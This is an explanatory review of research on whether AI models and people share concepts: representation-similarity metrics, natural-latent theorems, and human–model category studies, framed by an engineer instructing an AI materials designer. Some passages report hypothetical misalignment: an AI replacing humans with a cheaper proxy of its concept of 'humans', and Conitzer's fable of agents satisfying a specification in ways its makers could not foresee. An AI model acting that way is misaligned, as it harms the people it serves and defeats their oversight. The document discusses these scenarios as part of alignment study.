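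With 1,024 items to search, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA had an overlap of 0.135 for k = 10, so on average they shared between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items, the overlap was 0.008. The overlap falls because a larger collection contains closer matches, and these differ between the two models. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may both have the same other car as their nearest neighbour. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

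The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the items. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so a large test set does not make agreement impossible. Among a million items, better language models no longer tended to agree more with vision models when k was 10, but they did when k was 1% of the collection.

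Results from newer language models cast some doubt on the trend, even in the original test. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 old and new language models. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among the strongest recent ones. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by text prediction or commonsense completion.

They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. The neighbour results support this, but a further test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is harder to interpret. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language reached 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. When they compared only images from the same category, the figure was 77–85%.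 When they reduced each category to its average, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 correlation between the least similar pair of vision models. So relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language agreed nearly as well within categories as between categories, and least well when all pairs were ranked together.

Missing information in the captions explained only part of the low agreement. Longer image descriptions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models.

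### Spanning trees

Neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole set of inputs and uses distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances. For each model, all m inputs are connected by the shortest possible network of m − 1 links, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

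On the same 1,024 items, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods when it is measured only by which inputs are connected, rather than by geometry.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree. Each shared link was weighted by e^(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ), where d_A and d_B are its two lengths after rescaling. Equal lengths give a weight of 1, and a smaller τ (unrelated to the threshold above) is stricter. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At those three settings the spanning-tree score kept 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value, and neighbour overlap with the same weights fell almost in parallel. Some fall was inevitable, since the weights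 can only reduce a score. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter.

The tree may not add much beyond neighbour overlap, because the two measures' scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

### Criteria of different strength

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that these studies disagree largely because they use different tests. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Requiring two models to have the same distances is stronger than requiring the same distances up to a change of scale, which is stronger than requiring the same order of all distances from shortest to longest. Two models with the same order must also have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The tests form a mathematical lattice,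 in which some tests, such as those on neighbours and on trees, are neither stronger nor weaker than each other. Under the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, what two models share is the set of tests they pass.

The Platonic hypothesis describes the strongest form of agreement, in which idealised learners agree on all distances, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker forms. Models can share neighbours without agreeing on distances. If one network stretches long distances more than short ones without changing their order, every neighbour stays the same while CKA falls, in some cases almost to zero. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its proponents specify which differences between representations to ignore. If they ignore too many, convergence on a finite sample can become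 nearly trivial, and if they require identical distances, models with different designs will generally fail the test.

Shi and colleagues also reran parts of the earlier studies:

- On test sets of 256 to 16,384 images, quadrupling the set while keeping k at 10 multiplied the overlap between vision and language models by about 0.45. The factor was about 0.75 for pairs of vision models and 0.99 for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Chance would give 0.25. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in *Back into Plato's Cave* to the fact that a fixed k tests finer distinctions in a larger set.
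- Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining links usually exceeded chance, but there was no established tendency for larger models to share more of them.
- Calibrating the best score over all layers reversed the relation between CKA and model size in one family of language models, LLaMA-1, from 0.68 to −0.85. In another, Pythia, it barely changed (0.93 to 0.89). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and prepared the data as in the 2024 study, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested.

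They regard global convergence as an open question because of the last result. That result is weak evidence for or against convergence, because two of the four families had only three sizes each, and in a third, BLOOMZ, normalising the data differently turned the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap from positive to negative. The first result does not undermine Koepke and colleagues' main observation. A vision model and a language model do share few close neighbours, however one describes the change of test that reveals this.

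Results for models of matter conflict in a similar way. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong similarity between Orb-v3 and MACE when they averaged the representations of the atoms in each structure and applied a form of CKA to near neighbours only. Li and Walsh compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no shared neighbours between Orb-v3 and a group of models that included MACE. Shi and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the tests, the data or the averaging, and that finding out would require comparing both scores on the same samples. The averaging is a concern for the coating because a few fine channels involve only a small share of a film's atoms, and an average over the whole structure might barely reflect them.

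### What untrained networks score

Shuffling the pairs shows how similar two networks look by chance, but not how much of their similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026) checked this in *Convergence Without Understanding* using language models whose weights were still random. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and compared all 91 pairs. Average CKA was 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 before training to 0.435 after.

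A raw score of 0.6 or even 0.8 between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same things. Usama and Chang conclude that a common architecture makes networks similar at the start and that training makes them less similar. They did not correct CKA for chance, which matters when representations have more dimensions than there are inputs, as they usually do in models of this size. They also do not explain how an average of 0.612 for trained models fits with the values of 0.83 to 0.90 that they report elsewhere. But chance cannot account for the neighbour overlap, since it would contribute less than 0.01 with k = 5 and 800 problems. The overlap presumably arises because similar texts produce similar states even in a network with random weights.

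Shuffling would not remove this kind of similarity, because the similarity depends on both networks receiving the same text. Comparisons between pictures and captions are less prone to this problem, since a network with random weights has no obvious way to relate the pixels of a photograph to the words that describe it.

Other results in the same study suggest that similar representations need not lead to similar answers. The models' representations were more similar on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906). Similarity was high in the earlier layers (0.875) but low in the later ones (0.274), which are closer to the answer.

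### Which criterion a task vocabulary needs

For a task vocabulary, the specifier and the machine must agree on where each term stops applying. None of these scores measures that directly.

In the five-film example, every film has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the networks can still group the films differently. If each network divides the films in two at the widest gap, network A groups Q, R and S with T, leaving P alone, while network B groups them with P, leaving T alone.

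Two networks can also score high on a large set and still disagree about which items a term covers. Suppose 1,000 films are numbered in order of channel width. Network A places film i at i/1000, and network B places it at (i/1000)². Their neighbour overlap at k = 10 is 99.7%, and their CKA is 0.94. If each network applies "narrow" to the films in the lower half of its own scale, A applies it to 500 films and B to 707, so they disagree about 207 films.

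The engineer can correct this without changing any distances by setting film 600 as the last narrow film for both networks, which then classify all 1,000 films the same way. In the smaller example, putting the cut-off between S and T for both networks makes them agree about all five films, though CKA is still 0.29. So she does not need the networks to agree fully on distances. Even the order of the films matters only across the cut-off, because rearranging the first 600 among themselves would not change which films the term covers.

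Shi and colleagues give a more general reason why distances can differ harmlessly. Many networks compute their output by multiplying the last representation by a matrix. Stretching the representation in one direction and adjusting the matrix to compensate changes the distances without changing any output. The researchers trained simple networks of this kind to reconstruct their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite training set size reached a CKA of 0.99.

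Identical distances would not be enough for a shared vocabulary either, since two people with the same map can still draw a border in different places. Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. An internal state that occurs in response to both sound films and films with very fine channels could stand for "sound" or for "sound or finely channelled". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot decide between such readings. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how a system uses its representations in a task.

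In the example of 1,000 films, one instruction was enough because both networks had the films in the same order. Real vision and language models seem to differ in more than spacing. Shi and colleagues tried to convert the distances in one model into those in the other, first with a straight-line formula and then with any formula that kept the distances in the same order. The second approach typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. Most of the remaining mismatch therefore came from differences in which things are more alike in each model, which no order-preserving formula could remove.

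Neighbour overlap measures what the engineer needs for one kind of term, "the k things most like this one". If the two sides differ as much as DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA do, asking for the ten items most similar to one of the 1,024 would get her only one or two of the ten she had in mind.

Most terms, though, describe something narrower than overall similarity. "Non-porous" depends on the channels in a film, not its colour. Two networks could differ in which films they represent as similar, because one gives more weight to colour and the other to density, yet both could encode the width of the channels accurately. Their representations could also match on nearly everything else while neither encodes the channels.

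## When one side's concept can be recovered from the other's

For the word "non-porous" to work, the machine must have an internal variable that determines whether a film is non-porous, even if its representations look different from the engineer's. Good predictions alone do not ensure that it has one because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one model's concept must still be a function of another's.

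They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent, a variable the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Otherwise the latents may have nothing in common. In the coating example, the engineer is Alice and the machine is Bob.

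### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent is redundant and also mediates between the observables, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The table applies the two conditions to a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the states of two separate regions.

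| Variable | Does it mediate between the regions? | Does either region alone determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity of every molecule in the first region | Yes | No |
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C | No | Yes, unless the temperature is very close to 20°C |

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. It mediates because the chaotic motion of the molecules destroys almost every other connection between regions that are not too close together. The full list of molecules in the first region mediates trivially, because someone who has the list can learn nothing more about that region from the other. Knowing only that the gas is warmer than 20°C does not make the regions independent, because a very hot first region still makes a very hot second one more likely.

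### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant across them. In a simple version of the argument, Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them. Suppose that for some value of Λ, R could be "warm" with probability 0.7 or "cool" with probability 0.3. X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value of Λ, so the readings of R from each would also be independent and would disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. But R is redundant, so the two readings never disagree. Each value of Λ must therefore allow only one value of R.

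If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption. Bob's latent therefore determines hers, even if she knows nothing about how he models the gas. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since both mediate. For her latent to be a function of his in both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine it, which is the definition of redundancy. We must also assume that her latent mediates, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which everything determines. A concept that fails the test may still translate to a particular machine that happens to use it, but Alice cannot count on this before examining the machine.

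### Average uncertainty and rare cases

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It uses the conditional entropy H(R | Λ), which is the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Λ. If either observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, and mediation holds to within ε_med bits, then

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

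Their worked example is a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, meaning whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors more carefully halves this bound, and a normal approximation puts the true figure near 0.04.

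Individual coins differ widely from these averages. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, fewer than one batch in 1,000 has tails as its median. At 52%, about one batch in ten does, and at 50% about half do. Wentworth and Lorell point out that most of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. These make up only 6% of the possible biases, but their uncertainty is close to one bit. Translating bias into median therefore works almost perfectly for lopsided coins but fails at the boundary between heads and tails, where a fine distinction would lie.

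The approximate guarantee is also weak for rare properties. Suppose the engineer learns that the machine's latent determines whether a film leaks to within 0.058 bits. If 0.67% of all films leak, the uncertainty before anyone examines a film is

−0.0067 log₂ 0.0067 − 0.9933 log₂ 0.9933 ≈ 0.058 bits

A machine with no information about leaks would therefore meet the bound, and it could accept every leaking film.

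A tighter bound does help. Someone who always chooses the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong at most ε/2 of the time if the average uncertainty is ε bits. If 1% of films leak, the engineer needs an ε of at most 0.001 to be sure that translating this way misses no more than one leaking film in twenty. Even then, ε is an average over films as they normally occur, and a search for the hardest film may favour the ones this translation misses.

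### Terms that the theorem does not cover

Some systems have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent given that shared value. Take two sensors that each read 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. Because every combination of readings is possible, only constant functions of the two readings always match, and the sensors are not independent given a constant. Allowing approximation does not help much. If the latent is the first sensor's reading, the second leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If the latent is a constant, the sensors still share 0.53 bits of information given the latent. With sensors that agree 99% of the time, the first reading is a fairly good approximate natural latent, with an error of 0.08 bits.

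Whether the engineer's word "leaks" can be recovered from the machine's concepts depends on which observables she chooses. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two strips cut from the same film. Either strip reveals what the film is made of, but a channel in one strip may leave no trace in the other, so "leaks" is not redundant. A machine could explain everything the strips have in common by the film's composition and how it was made, without a latent for individual channels.

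Now let X₁ be the whole film today and X₂ the same film in a month. Heat will have moved every atom, but the channels will still be there, and either observation is enough to find them. "Leaks" is therefore redundant, so any latent that fully explains why next month's film resembles today's must determine whether the film leaks. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which a system conserves one component of its state while most of the rest is scrambled over time. The engineer gets her guarantee only if the machine models how films persist. A network trained to predict energies from atomic positions may not do this, and its training does not require its internal state to mediate between any two observations.

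Critics of Wentworth's earlier results similarly objected that the abstractions he derived depend on how one divides the world into variables. He replied that physics strongly favours variables that each describe one local patch of space, and that a creature's senses do not mix the states of five distant patches. One critic answered that physicists reasonably describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes the positions of all the particles. Locality would not settle the engineer's choice in any case, since two strips and two dates are both ordinary ways to divide a film. Several essays, including *Abstractions are not Natural*, question whether abstractions are independent of the observer.

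The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but the engineer wants the machine because it predicts materials better than she does. However, the predictions only have to match for the observables that define the term, so she and the machine could disagree about energies and still agree about which films have channels. If their agreement is only approximate, the guarantee can fail badly.

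In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents and a channel that carries a million-bit message. The first agent is almost certain that the channel works, so that the output equals the input. The second is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the opposite view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, while an empty variable is one for the second. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet the first contains a million bits of information and the second none. The two agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure.

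Fifty bits is small next to a million, but these agents hold opposite beliefs about the channel, so it would be surprising if their concepts matched. Wentworth and Lorell themselves suggest that this divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. As a partial fix, they prove a bound on how far two agents can differ for a particular natural latent, which they construct by resampling each variable given all the others. They call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

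Another approach is to look for latents that stay natural across models. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, if a latent is approximately natural over a weighted average of several models, whatever the weights, then it is approximately natural in each model separately. The essay's example is a set of models of share prices with "market conditions" as the latent. If one of the models returned random numbers, the latent would not stay approximately natural when the weights changed. An engineer whose term passed this test on several models of matter would have some reason to trust it in each of them, but not in a model she had left out.

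Even when one latent determines another, finding the translation may be difficult. The product of two large primes determines the primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from it on an ordinary computer. The theorem shows that a function from the machine's latent to the engineer's exists but puts no limit on how complicated it is. Critics had complained that Wentworth's results did not address how a mind encodes its abstractions, and he agreed. He also agreed that his earlier theorems relied too heavily on infinite limits, which the 2025 paper avoids by giving explicit errors for finite systems.

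Another criticism was that almost nobody had tested these ideas on real networks, although Wentworth presented the hypothesis as largely an empirical claim. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right definitions, and that persuading others could wait. Another critic wanted more attention to learning theory, because whether all minds form an abstraction depends on how much data and computation it takes to learn. The agents in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem have already finished learning, so the theorem does not address that question.

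### From a finer vocabulary to a coarser one

In the table of gas variables, each row determines the rows below it but not those above. The state of the molecules determines the temperature, and the temperature determines whether the gas is warmer than 20°C. Someone who knows only that the gas is warmer than 20°C cannot recover its temperature, let alone the state of its molecules.

The same holds between Alice and Bob if her latent is natural and his merely mediates. His latent determines hers, but it may contain any amount of detail that hers lacks. This direction suits giving instructions, because the machine can in principle work out which films the engineer's word covers. She is worse off when the machine has to choose among those films or describe its choice to her, because her terms do not distinguish between them.

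*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes an extreme version of this gap. It is a series of fictional memoirs from a world where ants have somehow aligned humans with their wishes. Conitzer worries that a superintelligent AI would have options that people could not have imagined and that human concepts fit badly. His argument does not involve latents, but the humans in his story do have a finer vocabulary than the ants. They know exactly what an anteater is and can tell which animals the ants want dead.

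In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. Both sides understand the word "anteater", but the ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have forbidden one, and the humans could not have explained it to them.

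Conitzer then tries several remedies, and each has a cost:

- If the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise, they can lead infected ants away from a colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug. Many colonies die.
- If the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, the humans put whole planets to work defending the ants. The ants stay on Earth, because moving them into space would require a different kind of hill.
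- If the humans must do what the ants would want with full understanding, a council has to decide whether ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

He limits the argument to AI that surpasses people as thoroughly as people surpass ants, and says that systems that are superhuman in only some areas may need different treatment. The coating designer is one such system. Its engineer may have no word for a film with a few very fine channels, but she will understand one once she sees a cross-section, whereas no ant can learn what a fungus is. Her difficulty is closer to that of the anteater farm, because she has to realise that such a film is possible before she can rule it out.

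### The dispute over alien concepts

The theorem does not establish how many human concepts are natural latents. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth grants that a network's ontology, its internal system of concepts, could in principle differ so much from ours that no faithful mapping exists. He does not expect this, and he takes results from interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, as evidence against it.

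In his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth compares his view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He expects most human concepts to have faithful and reasonably short translations into a strong AI's ontology. His best guess is that Yudkowsky expects the AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien wherever it matters. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10–20%.

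On the alien view, as Wentworth reconstructs it, a human concept might have a translation, but an extremely long one. Developers would then need very high precision to install it, and any error would matter once the AI optimised hard. They could not reliably tell the system to follow instructions, because it could not represent what the instructions meant. A system that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth thinks it would be reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe at 99% if this view were right.

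Yudkowsky's own statements support part of this account. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he wrote that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and is not built from the concepts people use. His reply to Wentworth's essay is more qualified. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects some agreement on concepts used only to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on reflective ones, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly because of how their own minds work, and an AI might have seven categories for how well different methods work on a problem but none that matches "easy". He could imagine finding a mapping even there. Martin Randall, a commenter, points out the contrast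 between the two statements.

Yudkowsky regards both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective. A commenter replies that anything that predicts people well needs an efficient model of what they value, so human values should be among its concepts anyway. Another asks whether two random people would have the same problem with each other's concepts, and others answer that two human brains are far more alike than a human brain and an AI.

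Yudkowsky and Wentworth may disagree less about concepts than Wentworth's essay suggests. Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue what its builders intend, even if a short translation of their goal exists, and he guesses that more of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth responds that he shares this doubt and is mostly hopeful about methods other than training an AI towards a goal. Neither claims that a machine with the right concept will therefore act on it.

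Yudkowsky's distinctions are more useful for the coating designer than a general verdict on whether machines think as we do. "Crystal" is the kind of predictive concept on which he expects some agreement. "Coating" concerns what people do with a layer, and "easy to apply" depends on the dexterity and patience of the person applying it. The argument that a good predictor of people would learn such concepts does not apply, because the designer has only predicted atoms. The engineer would have to replace "easy to apply" with limits on viscosity and curing temperature.

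## Broad categories and fine distinctions in people and models

Most experiments that compare human concepts with those of machines use models of text or photographs. These models learn from material that people wrote, chose or labelled, so they should match human concepts better than a coating designer trained only on atomic data. They match people fairly well on broad categories but usually do worse on distinctions within a category, as Koepke and colleagues also concluded when they compared vision models with language models. How much worse depends on the model and on what the researchers measure.

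### Categories and their typical members

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, against three classic psychological studies from the 1970s. Together, these studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, and record how typical of its category people found each item.

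To test the categories, Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort words by their embeddings (their representations inside a model) into as many groups as people use. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones. Every model did better than chance, and the average score was about 0.45 for embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 for those from each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size.

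A test of typicality correlated people's ratings with how close each item's embedding lies to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

The two scores use different scales, so 0.55 and 0.15 are not directly comparable. The typicality test also relies on one distance measure, and a model could encode typicality in some other way. Models seem to do better when researchers ask them to rate typicality. In a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

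Shani and colleagues explain the weak typicality results by a difference in aims: models compress what they learn as tightly as they can, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly. Their evidence is a score for any grouping of n items into groups of sizes n_c,

L = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ_c n_c log₂ n_c + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

where the first two terms give the number of bits a group reveals about an item, and β, which they set to 1, weights the spread within groups. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. But k-means chooses groups that keep this spread small, so the result follows partly from the method.

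A poor match on typicality need not damage a task vocabulary. Two people can disagree about whether a robin or a sparrow is the better example of a bird and still count both as birds. But typicality matters when the specifier leaves the machine to choose one member of a category. An engineer who asks for "a coating" probably has something ordinary in mind, and a machine with no sense of what is ordinary may return one she would never have thought of.

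### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied categories one level more specific. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. Eight open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral generations did the same. For each concept, the researchers compared the five examples that people produced most readily with the five that each model produced most readily. On average, the lists shared between 10% and 24% of their entries, depending on the model.

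Many of these mismatches are harmless. For "dog", people's first five answers were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The model Nemo-12B listed beagle and Siberian husky instead of dachshund and chihuahua. Sometimes a model gave more correct answers than people did, as when Llama-3.1-70B named 26 real kinds of orchid and people named five. Other answers were errors about what a word covers. One model gave the calf as a kind of leg, and another listed eucalyptus and maple as kinds of fir.

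In a second test, Pedrotti and colleagues gave each model up to ten of the human examples and checked which category name made the sentence "these are types of ..." most probable. The models picked the right concept out of 187 everyday ones 84–98% of the time. When they chose among only 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, they were right 38–64% of the time.

So a broader term is not always easier for a model. The test does favour everyday concepts such as "fir", because an example often contains the name of its concept, as "Christmas fir" does. The researchers also suspect that text links kinds of fir with "fir" more often than with "plant". Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a model will apply "plant" more reliably than "fir" just because it draws fewer distinctions.

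The models also had trouble with typicality at this level. Given the first and last examples on the human list, they had to pick the one people produced more readily, so chance accuracy was 50%. Llama-3.1-70B, the best model overall, was right for 73% of the concepts with up to five common examples but only 61% of those with more than ten.

### Word senses in recent models

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tests newer and stronger models. In word sense disambiguation, a model sees a word in context and chooses its meaning from a dictionary's list of senses. The dictionary here is WordNet, which draws very fine distinctions. For "study", it separates the activity of investigating something from the report that describes the findings.

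The test set has 4,861 items. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 61.6%. Phi-4 Mini, a small open model, scores 64.0%, Llama 4 Maverick 87.6% and GPT-5.5 95.6%. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score close to 95%. These scores would probably be lower if the models had to state a word's sense without a list of definitions to choose from.

Philippov and colleagues then examined a harder subset. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on an earlier version of the test set and selected the 363 items on which at least six disagreed with the existing label. Three professional lexicographers reviewed these items independently. The researchers kept the 307 items on which at least two lexicographers chose the same sense and used that sense as the label, which changed 211 labels.

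On the 307 items, the three leading models scored between 64.8% and 68.1%. The researchers then regraded the same answers after merging WordNet's senses into broader ones, and the scores rose to about 87%.

They attribute most of the fine-grained drop to WordNet rather than the models, because the lexicographers had trouble with the same distinctions. All three chose the same fine sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items, but the same broader sense for 63.1%. In a sentence about a court ruling, for example, two of them gave "evidence" its everyday sense and the third its legal sense.

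Merging senses can never lower a score, so the researchers checked how much of the gain was automatic. Random merges into groups of the same sizes raised the models' scores by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22 points for the actual merges. The broader senses therefore combine meanings that models tend to confuse. The researchers had devised these senses for a learners' dictionary, but three public alternatives also raised the average score, to between 78% and 81%.

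Their explanation fits the broader senses well but accounts for only part of the fine-grained errors. The table gives the average agreement on the 307 items as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

| Who is compared | Fine senses | Broader senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

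With fine senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with each other, and the difference was statistically significant. The lexicographers were unanimous on 124 of the 307 items and split two to one on the other 183, so on average each of them matched the final label about 80% of the time. The models matched it 65–68% of the time, although this comparison favours the lexicographers because their own votes set the labels.

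The dictionary alone also doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. If WordNet's fine distinctions were arbitrary, the models would have no reason to agree with each other more than experts do. The models seem to distinguish senses fairly consistently, but differently from the lexicographers. Philippov and colleagues suggest that models share biases because they train on overlapping data. The dictionary did not prevent the experts from agreeing on the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text". All three lexicographers took "negotiation" to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models chose the sense of a discussion meant to produce an agreement.

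The researchers selected the hard items for difficulty, so results on them are also a poor guide to how often fine distinctions fail in general. GPT-5.5 makes about half of all its errors on these 307 items, which are 6% of the test set. On the rest, it disagrees with the label about 2.4% of the time, and some of those labels may be wrong, since the lexicographers did not review them. A strong language model therefore applies most fine senses the way the dictionary's annotators did.

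Whether merging senses is acceptable in a task depends on what the specifier wants. The difference between the two senses of "evidence" matters little to someone learning English but could decide a lawyer's case.

### Whether fine agreement improves with capability

On word senses, models have roughly closed a gap of almost nine points with a human expert. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored 82.5% on 400 items from the earlier version of the test set and a human expert scored 91.25%. Without the corrected labels, GPT-5.5 would score about 92% on nearly the whole of that set.

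The older open models show a less consistent pattern. Shani and colleagues found that a model's architecture mattered more than its size for both categories and typicality. They needed access to embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. In the Italian study, the overlap with the five examples people gave most readily rose only from 14% for the smallest Llama model (3 billion parameters) to 21% for the largest (70 billion).

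Part of the difference probably comes from what each study measures. Philippov and colleagues ask a model to apply a word to a case, which is what a task requires. A model may get better at this even if the distances between its embeddings, and the order in which it produces examples, stay unlike ours. But a language model can improve by learning from more text, which a model of atoms doesn't have.

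### Eight classes and a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that networks trained on coarser distinctions organised the world more as people do, by one measure of similarity. They took an existing network's representations of the photographs in ImageNet and found the three directions along which these varied most. Dividing the photographs at the median along each direction gave eight classes, and they trained new networks from scratch to sort photographs into these classes. Each label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

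The human data came from 12,340 people who looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Earlier researchers had used 4.7 million of these choices to estimate how similar people find any two of 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner correlated these estimates with the similarities inside each network. The networks with eight classes matched people better than networks of the same design with 1,000 classes, and better than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Networks trained on broad classes with only about 1% of the training photographs still did better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

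The advantage held for AlexNet-style networks, whose design dates from 2012, and for three more modern designs. Eight classes defined without an existing network, by combining three distinctions (natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, indoor or outdoor), also gave a better match with human similarity judgements than the 1,000 classes. But the choice of classes mattered. When photographs were divided by their pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the resulting networks matched recordings from human and monkey brains poorly.

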